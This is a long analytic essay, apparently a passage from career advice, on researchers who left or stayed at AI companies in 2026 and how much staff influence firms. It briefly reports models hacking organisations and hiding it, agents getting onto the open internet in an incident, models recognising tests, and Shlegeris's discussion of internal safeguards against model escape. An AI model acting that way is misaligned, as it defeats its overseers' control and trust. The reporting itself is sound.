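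### The researchers who left

In 2024 a worried researcher could leave one AI company for another that seemed more careful. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, also left OpenAI that year. But departures aren't always protests. Safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI, according to the technology site VKTR, which also named two researchers who left Anthropic to "start something new".

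None of the six people in the next table announced a move to another AI company. The table lists them in the order they publicly explained their decisions in 2026.

| Person | Employer | Work | Time there | Main reason given | Equity | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Safety | At least two years | Pressure to set values aside, and a wish to do other work | Some had probably vested | Writing, coaching and perhaps a poetry degree |
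| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, after OpenAI | Capabilities | Four months | The companies are racing irresponsibly | Gave up unvested Anthropic shares, kept OpenAI equity | Left the industry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | Safety | – | Companies underinvest in safety and the public can't see the risks | – | METR |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Safety | – | AI isn't safe enough to start improving itself rapidly | – | METR |
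| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Safety | – | Capabilities are improving much faster than alignment | – | Helping more people work on catastrophic risk |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | Capabilities | Almost two years | Lost confidence that Anthropic makes the world better | Some had probably vested | Talking to people across the industry |

According to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*, Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since it was formed in early 2025. In the resignation letter he reproduced in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he told colleagues that he had achieved what he wanted there. He had studied why models flatter their users, deployed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. He also said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions",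 in himself, in the company and in society.

Landymore complained that the letter was painfully short of specifics. Sharma partly explained why in a footnote. He had discussed the pressures more fully in two documents, one about transparency and accountability inside Anthropic, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. Outsiders therefore know that a senior safety researcher felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but not which decisions he had in mind. He also praised his colleagues warmly and wanted to do different work, so it would be a mistake to read the letter purely as a protest.

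Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left in the same week in February. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) included both exits in a series of departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in which people warned about safety, ethics and the rush to make money from AI.

Within one week in September, Coxon, Benton, Engels and Chughtai all published their reasons for leaving. At least two of them had left weeks earlier, so the timing of the posts doesn't show that one resignation set off the others. Engels had left three weeks before he posted. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that he had left two weeks earlier and had always meant to explain himself at some point, but that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. Coxon's example seems to have encouraged Benton to speak, not to resign.

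Benton used to manage a team at Anthropic that studied how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves. He thought competition pushed every leading company to spend too little on safety, because they have so much to lose by falling behind. He didn't single out Anthropic, but he suspected that it had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits, claims companies racing to build machines* (2026) printed a post in which he argued that the public learned of that attack only because OpenAI's agents got onto the open internet, and that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He wanted companies to disclose how close they are to AI that improves itself, report accidents and near misses, and get independent assurance that they meet minimum standards. He thought METR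 was an obvious place to work on this.

Engels's choice is more informative to a candidate than most because he had good alternatives. He enjoyed his work on Google DeepMind's safety team and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Some of his friends and family found the move to METR strange. He accepted that self-improving AI could bring great benefits if it were safe, but he thought researchers didn't know how to make it safe enough. He saw recent incidents in which models hacked organisations and hid what they were doing as a warning.

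Chughtai, who did alignment research at Google DeepMind in London, thought humanity might be running out of time. But he believed people could still get through AI development safely if the companies coordinated to avoid a "manic race", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*.

All three had done safety work, and in their posts they mostly complained about the race. They didn't call their own research useless. Someone who agrees with them about the race could still think that somebody needs to continue that research, and has to do it inside a company.

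### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years researching pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

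He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. Nolan reported that he believed Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but raced anyway, because they thought no rival would behave as responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. The article also says he thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves to develop this kind of AI.

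The next day he gave an interview to Axios (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). He didn't report any wrongdoing at Anthropic, although the headline called him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in checking its models. He said models were also becoming harder to monitor, since they now often recognise when they are being tested. He sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China at Anthropic, which could help people there justify pushing ahead.

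He saw no compromise, but that is only slightly reassuring. Four months is a short time to catch a company breaking its own rules, particularly for someone who trains models rather than deciding when to release them. He could compare the two companies' cultures better than most people, because he had worked at both.

Coxon told Mills that staff have to stay six months before any shares vest, and that he left two months short of that. The size of his grant isn't public, but suppose, for illustration, that it was $1 million and vested evenly over four years. By staying two more months he would have received an eighth of it, or $125,000. He would have had to stay much longer for the other $875,000, so he would have lost that by resigning in November as well.

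Turning down a sum like that is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He said he no longer had anything to gain by talking up Anthropic's value, but he kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still has a financial interest in the industry. He would probably lose money if his warning slowed both companies, and he might gain some if it damaged only Anthropic. His criticism of OpenAI, which was if anything harsher than his criticism of Anthropic, went against his financial interest.

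The AI researcher Nathan Lambert criticised the episode in his newsletter, Interconnects. He believed that Coxon was sincere and disliked the personal attacks on him. But he thought the chance that AI kills everyone was too low to be worth discussing, and wanted people to debate biological threats and cyberattacks on infrastructure instead. He expects AI to speed up AI research without causing an explosion of progress, because models are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and people and organisations still slow the work down.

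Lambert also noted that the announcement was well prepared. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspected that Coxon had told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to share the news, which he considered normal practice. He thought nobody expected the posts to spread so widely. If he is right, the publicity reflects good planning and timing, and doesn't show that Coxon's views are more common or better founded than those of people who resigned quietly.

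Lambert also has an interest here, because he supports open models, which anyone can download. He says he feels exposed in the current climate because a serious attack with one could lead to severe restrictions. One of his readers replied that the Hugging Face attack already showed a substantial risk of losing control, before any explosion of progress. Lambert thinks the companies monitor their models too loosely and may not become careful enough, so he agrees with Coxon more than their different views on extinction would suggest.

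### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon the day after the announcement. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that people at the company really believed AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best", but said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

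Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey in which a typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the comparison suggests, because it covers only ten years and the survey question had no time limit.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed much of what Coxon had said, speaking for himself rather than the company. In his experience, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He also thought researchers had no reliable way to align a model, only methods that nudge it towards better behaviour.

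Neither reply is a full defence of staying. The Next Web understood Hubinger to accept the argument that if a company stops, whoever worries least will take the lead. That may well be his view, but he didn't say so in the reply. The closest he came to giving a reason was saying that the company is trying its best, which could still be far too little.

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, but their different jobs might explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. A pretraining researcher who decides the race is reckless is contributing to it, while an alignment researcher who decides the same can think his work is needed more than ever. Carlsmith, who would not rule out that Anthropic does harm overall, named Hubinger as an example of someone who seemed right to work there. If the right choice depends on the job, both men could have chosen correctly.

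Benton and Engels both did safety work and still left for METR, so doing that work doesn't determine whether someone stays. Benton thought the public knew too little about the risks. Engels cited the danger of superintelligent AI itself, though Hubinger sees much the same danger and has stayed.

### Zarkesh's change of mind

Zarkesh published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) almost three months after Coxon's account. He dated it 26 November and updated it on 1 December. He wrote that he had joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research how models can learn to use computers, and had come to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He left around the end of summer 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

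He believed the company sincerely set out to be more careful than others and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares immensely about the world. He credited it with real sacrifices, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next big pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

He argued that good intentions had made it easier for the staff to justify racing. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, then keeping it ahead seems altruistic, even when that means compromising on safety. He thought this explained how its strategy had changed. At first its leaders weren't sure they should do capabilities research at all. Then they planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually they decided it was desirable to push towards AI that improves itself.

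The argument relies on rivals being worse, so staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh said that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions." He had been proud of his work, and it upset him to think it might have done harm. His colleagues were clever and well-meaning and shared many of his biases, which made the biases hard to notice. He had begun to question Anthropic's effect on the world while he still worked there, but until he left he didn't see how far he had been reasoning towards the answer he wanted.

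Agents in the valuation experiments underestimated their bias in the same way. While Zarkesh was at Anthropic, he described its culture as a "hive mind", according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. But he hadn't realised that Anthropic's distrust of other companies might be turning its most important partners into enemies.

Some people who stay are more confident in their own judgment. In the dispute over Carlsmith's equity, one of them felt sure that his shares added very little to his other biases. Carlsmith wrote that when he joined, he had no strong enough reason to mistrust the conclusions he would reach later. Zarkesh's experience gives him such a reason, although a single case is weak evidence. An employee who has judged her own bias correctly would feel as sure as one who has badly underestimated it. Outsiders can therefore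 learn very little from these employees' confidence, though their arguments about AI may still be good.

Zarkesh's own conclusions need the same scrutiny. He spent much of the three months after he left in hundreds of conversations with people at rival companies, safety researchers and journalists. He became much more convinced of his doubts and decided that he had been too prejudiced against Sam Altman of OpenAI. He may have been seeing more clearly, or he may have been absorbing the views of the people around him, as he had at Anthropic. Having given up his job, he also has a reason to believe that he was right to leave. The best evidence for his account is that Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, noticed the same suspicion of it at Anthropic. But Coxon said so in September and Zarkesh may have read it, so the two accounts may not be independent.

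Lambert also thinks that working at these companies distorts people's views, but by making them overestimate the danger of AI. He and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic find staff there, especially at Anthropic, out of touch and full of a "religious energy". Zarkesh thinks staff underestimate the harm their own company does. Both could be right, because the two beliefs support each other. The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the more it seems to matter that the most careful company wins, and the easier it is to feel that her work there is vital.

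### How typical these people are

Zarkesh wrote that not many people leave Anthropic. The four former employees in the table are equal to less than 0.1% of its roughly 5,300 staff, and the two safety researchers to less than 2% of the 119 safety staff that the firm Glass.ai counted there in March 2026. Others left without explaining why, and journalists rarely write about people who are content with their jobs, so published accounts probably overrepresent people who left in alarm.

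Not everyone who stays is satisfied, either. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Lambert, who disagrees with Coxon, believes a substantial group of staff at these companies share his views, though he isn't sure they are a majority.

Insiders' impressions of their colleagues are harder to use. Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'* quotes Benton as saying that many of his colleagues were "terrified" by the risks, and Marks thought that senior staff were the most worried. Both men led safety teams, whose members probably joined because they were already worried. Their impressions are weak evidence of what sales staff think, and Anthropic advertises more jobs in sales than in research. Hindustan Times also mistakenly attributed Coxon's career and some of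 his words to Benton, which is a good reason to read the letters themselves.

Grantmakers have published fewer accounts of this kind. Carlsmith and Karnofsky are two of the best-known people to leave Open Philanthropy in recent years, and both later joined Anthropic. Carlsmith called the funder "a truly rare degree of good", despite its many flaws. Someone who left because she thought its grants did harm might describe it very differently, but she might not do so publicly if she hoped it would fund her next project.

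## What staff have changed at AI companies

Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, but both wanted AI companies to behave differently. The economist Albert Hirschman compared these two strategies in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave it ("exit") or complain in the hope of improving it ("voice"). Managers learn that something is wrong when they see people leave, and they also learn what it is if they listen to complaints.

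Hirschman thought that easy exit could weaken voice, because fewer people complain when they can easily leave, and those who care most about quality tend to leave first. In his example, a state school gets worse and the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. An AI company could lose its best internal critics in the same way.

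But exit and voice can also strengthen each other. Hirschman later acknowledged that in East Germany in 1989, mass emigration drove people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. In an essay looking back on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that he had wanted to persuade economists that voice can complement exit and sometimes replace it. At Anthropic, exit similarly led to voice on a small scale when Coxon's resignation prompted Hubinger and Marks to speak publicly.

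His framework suggests that complaints will carry weight when the people making them could credibly leave and the company would struggle without them. Both conditions hold unusually well for top AI researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay packages for the most sought-after reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep such people.

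However, the prediction fits capabilities researchers better than safety researchers. A company may fall behind its rivals if it loses its best pretraining expert, while losing a safety researcher may only mean that one fewer person asks for delays.

Besides threatening to leave, staff can influence a company by doing safety work themselves or persuading their managers. Former staff and their outside allies can publish research, talk to journalists or campaign for laws.

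### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025) that doing the safety work may help even if the company's leaders don't care about it. He imagines a company that talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models will work against it. Ten of its employees do. They have little influence, so they have to make it easier for the company to put up with them than to fire them.

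Their safeguards have to take few resources and be easy for everyone else to comply with, because colleagues would soon get rid of anything that slowed them down. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. They could use it to gather evidence that the models are dangerous, make it harder for a model to escape, and do alignment research. He doesn't expect them to meet the standard he associates with a very cautious developer, which is a less than 1% chance of its AIs escaping in their first year of use. But he thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk.

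He also wants outsiders to develop techniques that such a small team could adopt. Redwood does this kind of research, so the argument supports his own organisation's work.

The best objection came from a commenter who drew on experience at Google. The commenter argued that almost every useful safety measure disturbs other people's work, since even finding out what other teams are doing means bothering them. One likely exception, the commenter said, was reviewing records of how the company has used its own models.

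The commenter also thought 3% of the computing power was far too much to expect. At a company with 1,000 researchers, the ten would make up 1% of them, and they would probably get less than an equal share because their work is less useful to the company than their colleagues' work. The commenter guessed 0.3%, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, but still thought they could do useful safety research with it. So the case for the ten depends more on how much cooperation they need than on how much computing power they get.

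Other readers of *Ten people on the inside* worried that the company might stop hiring people who care about misalignment, since they cause trouble, or might move its most advanced work into a small secret project. One suggested that people who have quit knew how much they could achieve inside. If so, their departures are evidence that ten people would achieve less than Shlegeris hopes.

Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, although he says it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would try to implement reasonable safeguards anyway. This fits Hirschman's example of a school, which suffers most when the last demanding parents leave.

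### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

The most successful use of staff leverage at an AI company had little to do with safety. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, almost all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The company reinstated him within days, and he still ran it in autumn 2026. It helped the staff that investors also wanted him back. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

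Hirschman's framework predicts this, because the staff had somewhere to go and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. But they used their power to defeat the board that was supposed to put the company's mission above its profits. The case for joining an AI company because its staff are powerful therefore depends on what most of them would use that power for. Anthropic's employees could face a similar choice if the founders ever ask them to help overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

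OpenAI's safety researchers had less success. The Superalignment team reportedly never got its promised share of computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. In an invented example, OpenAI has secured 100 units by that date, uses 100 units in the first year and doubles its use every year. It would then use 1,500 units over the four years, and the team's 20 units would be 1.3% of that. One of Shlegeris's readers similarly guessed that 3% of a company's computing power would probably be more than OpenAI had promised.

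The Superalignment researchers could easily find other jobs, as Leike did at Anthropic, so their threat to leave was credible. But OpenAI didn't need them to build its next product, and other teams wanted the same chips. That same spring, the company changed its exit agreements after a public outcry, a change that required no computing power.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

A written policy can save safety staff from having to win the same argument before every launch. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped its responsible scaling policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for training and releasing new models. It also says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned on these stricter safeguards in May 2025.

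In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge it had made almost two and a half years earlier to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments were doing little about AI safety, and one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, a company would probably need help from national security agencies to protect its models from the most capable foreign governments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

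Karnofsky, one of the best-known safety-minded insiders, led the work on the new policy and argued for dropping the pledge, so the pressure to drop it didn't come only from people who cared about profit. Safety-minded insiders may therefore support loosening an AI company's rules instead of preventing it.

He may have been right. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause, which originally applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened it to let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards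 or a pause.

They still thought losing the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken an explicit promise to pause, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They expected a much weaker reaction if it now publicly reported that the risk was too high and released the model anyway. They also worried that other companies would copy the change, since 11 had adopted similar policies.

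Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built. It added non-binding public goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. It shares unredacted versions with many of its staff, who can object more effectively when they know more about the risks. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could also have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve the release of its most capable models. According to Anthropic's list of versions, it revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

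The filters that safety staff built outlasted the promise about what the company would do later. This is some evidence for Nanda's advice to build safeguards before anyone needs them.

### The July letter and the September commitments

In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI company employees, by Nolan's count, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in an attempt to deal with the competition between the companies. The signatories said that industry, governments and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and improve oversight.

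The letter's request was modest, since the signatories asked for a way to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. Company leaders signed it too, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Executives who already want a coordinated slowdown may welcome a letter like this because it shows rivals and governments that their staff would support one.

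When Coxon resigned on 8 September, he urged researchers to "call for different conditions", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He suggested agreements between companies on the pace of development or a temporary ban on some improvements in AI capabilities. Within a week, the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing AI research, and their companies committed to giving independent evaluators much closer access.

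Coxon's resignation may not be what changed the two companies' policies. Before Coxon left, Amodei had signed the July statement and Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly urged the industry to slow down, according to Mint's *Anthropic researcher quits over industry's rush to build self-improving AI*. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors how responsible it was, so it already had reasons to look careful when Coxon put pressure on it.

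The attack on Hugging Face makes it even harder to separate the causes. Coxon thought such incidents had made agreements between American companies more feasible, as quoted in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He also said that METR's report on the attack, published less than two weeks before he resigned, had shocked him. The attack may therefore have led to both his resignation and the chief executives' statements, in which case the resignation may not have caused the statements.

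The resignation probably still affected the timing. Coxon's posts had drawn so much attention that a chief executive already planning to call for a slowdown would have had good reason to do it that week.

By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let METR examine some of their internal work. Anthropic had also delayed a big pretraining run, according to Zarkesh, but he didn't say whether staff pressure caused the delay. A company can also restart a training run much more easily than it can break a binding agreement with its rivals.

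### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In autumn 2026, critics discovered that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft of a federal AI law. Wiblin described the draft in detail and argued that the law would make it extremely hard for anyone to stop a company from doing something dangerous.

Under the draft, the US government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a particular federal court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not defer to the regulator. Even if the government won, the order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again. Wiblin wasn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within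 the next year would be enough to get an order.

The draft would also stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. This would override much of the main AI legislation in California, Illinois and New York. Another clause seemed designed to prevent states from halting a dangerous model, although the leaked text didn't connect it to the section that limits state powers.

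Wiblin could see why Anthropic might not want to give the Trump administration broad powers over it, since some officials were very hostile to the company. But he thought this was a reason to let the states keep their powers, or at least to let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court.

After fierce criticism online, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, but Wiblin says Amodei blamed communication. The company promised to rewrite the part that limits state powers. When Wiblin wrote, it seemed willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether companies have kill switches, but not to let states themselves halt the training or release of models.

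It isn't clear how much Anthropic's staff contributed to this partial retreat. Wiblin complained that the company had promoted the draft in a way that made it hard for insiders or outsiders to object. He then asked its employees to speak up, which suggests he thought they hadn't yet done enough. Hirschman's framework assumes that people notice when an organisation is getting worse, and an employee who is willing to resign over a policy has no leverage if she learns about it from a leak.

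### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times printed as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Balesni, Korbak and Wang had all worked on monitoring the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should keep such monitoring possible. The following summer, AI company staff were discussing new designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning.

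Balesni posted a proposal against such designs in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had written the proposal. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak warned that METR wouldn't get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wang signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

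OpenAI went along with some of this. Balesni says the company authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal. It allowed METR a limited investigation and put Korbak on the team that worked with it. Its research leaders also said they agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to keeping models' reasoning visible.

Then on 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week after the first interviews, the company called all three to separate meetings at the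 same time and fired them.

OpenAI says its investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it didn't fire the employees for raising safety concerns. It says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

The three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. The three also say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak describes disappearing messages as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang says the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem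 with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear.

Wiblin thought the official reasons looked like pretexts, because OpenAI gave a different reason for each person but fired all three at once. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said the accusations now seemed false and that OpenAI had most likely fired some people close to the leak to make a point. He was writing in support of employees who want to organise, and OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders test his theory.

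Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that many of their colleagues also break, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly against people who had caused trouble. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned. If some of them had also used Signal and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would be much more credible.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in saying so. But the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong. In October the three wrote to OpenAI's board, urging it to work with external safety organisations.

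The case also shows a limit to Hirschman's prediction, because OpenAI fired these people even though they were skilled and the field has a severe shortage of talent. Alexander argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave together, a company would want to negotiate. The 2023 crisis supports his view that staff have more power when they act together, though almost everyone was on the same side in that case.

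### How good the record is

Despite these setbacks, Wiblin calls the record of people who hold AI companies to account "actually pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" that has gone into it. He credits the companies' fear of losing staff and the many people inside them who want to do the right thing. His claim covers journalists and campaigners as well as employees, so it could be true even if employees achieved little by themselves.

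Curi has some of the best evidence that staff influence AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. The company also backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation.

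OpenAI says that what it sees in its own technology ultimately determines its policies. People close to the companies told Curi that executives now expect some regulation and want to shape it in their favour. Both explanations account for the positions on the bills better than they account for the cancelled donation, so the donation is stronger evidence of staff influence. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That source had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, but may have wanted to make the company look weak.

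The cases also differ in how much they would slow the company down.

| What staff or critics wanted | Would it slow development? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's return to OpenAI | No | Reinstated him within days |
| Fairer exit agreements at OpenAI | No | Dropped the practice |
| No second Brockman donation | No | He cancelled it |
| A weaker limit on state powers in Anthropic's bill | Only if a state used its powers | Promised a partial rewrite |
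| Computing power for Superalignment | Probably | Promised it but reportedly didn't deliver |
| No AI designs that hide their reasoning | Possibly | OpenAI's research leaders agreed in principle |
| A slower race | Yes | Leaders endorsed it, and Anthropic delayed a training run |

The companies gave way to staff most completely when doing so didn't slow them down. The main exception is Anthropic's delayed training run, which came after a serious security incident, when the public was alarmed and the chief executive already favoured going slower. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and they include only cases that became public. But someone who joins an AI company to slow it down will probably have a harder time than someone who wants it to change a contract.

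When a company does what its staff want, they may deserve little of the credit. If public alarm alone would lead companies to grant six out of ten requests, and staff pressure raised this to eight, the staff would have caused only two of the eight successes. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Two extra successes could still be well worth having if the requests were important and making them took only a letter.

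Outsiders also see an unrepresentative sample of what staff do. They seldom hear about requests that managers quietly refused, which makes the record look better than it is. They also miss safeguards that nobody opposed and harmful plans that executives never proposed because they expected their researchers to object. Wiblin may therefore be right about the record, but the public cases can't show it. They better support the narrower claim that staff can sometimes stop a company from doing something embarrassing.

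Staff may also lose this influence. It depends on researchers being hard to replace, and Alexander thinks AI could begin to make them obsolete as soon as 2027. If an employee keeps quiet until she is senior enough to be heard, the company may no longer need her by then.

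## Organising, whistleblowing and outside evaluation

Without resigning, an employee who wants to use her influence before it fades can organise with colleagues, report a danger to the authorities, or talk to outside evaluators whom the company has let into its offices. Each option makes a company job a little easier to defend, because she can still act when her manager says no. But the evaluators also weaken one of the main arguments for taking the job, since they can now see much of what staff see without working for the company.

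### Quit or stay

Scott Alexander made his case for organising after a dispute about resignations. He had argued against a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By his definition, its supporters want worried employees to quit even if they do alignment research and even if their company is better than its rivals. Mowshowitz summarised and disputed his argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

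Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, everything else. He supports a pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and he expects many of the good outcomes to come from Plan C. Plan C goes better if the companies employ people who take misalignment seriously, so he thinks a wave of resignations would badly damage it for a small chance of a pause.

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but doubts that every person or group has to. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway. He thinks quitting and raising the alarm obviously works. He distinguishes a few more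 resignations from everybody leaving at once, and expects that a reasonable number of resignations would help even Plan C, though he isn't sure.

Much of the dispute is over how dangerous the world is without a pause. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, and gives a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him it was wild to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. Mowshowitz sees several ways the risk could exceed 90%, including the companies bungling a method that could have worked.

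Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of surviving. These numbers are invented, as are the two that follow, though the 75% is close to Alexander's view. If the chance of surviving without a pause is 75%, a resignation improves the overall odds of survival only if it raises the chance of a pause by more than about 4.5 times as much as it lowers the chance of surviving without one. If the chance of surviving without a pause is only 10%, the two changes need only be about equal. Two people who agree about the effects of a resignation could therefore disagree about whether to resign, because they differ on how likely humanity is to survive without a pause.

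Alexander's argument for staying is stronger for an alignment researcher than for a pretraining engineer. An alignment researcher who leaves takes much more safety expertise with her, which makes the company less able to carry out Plan C.

### Alexander's case for employee organisations

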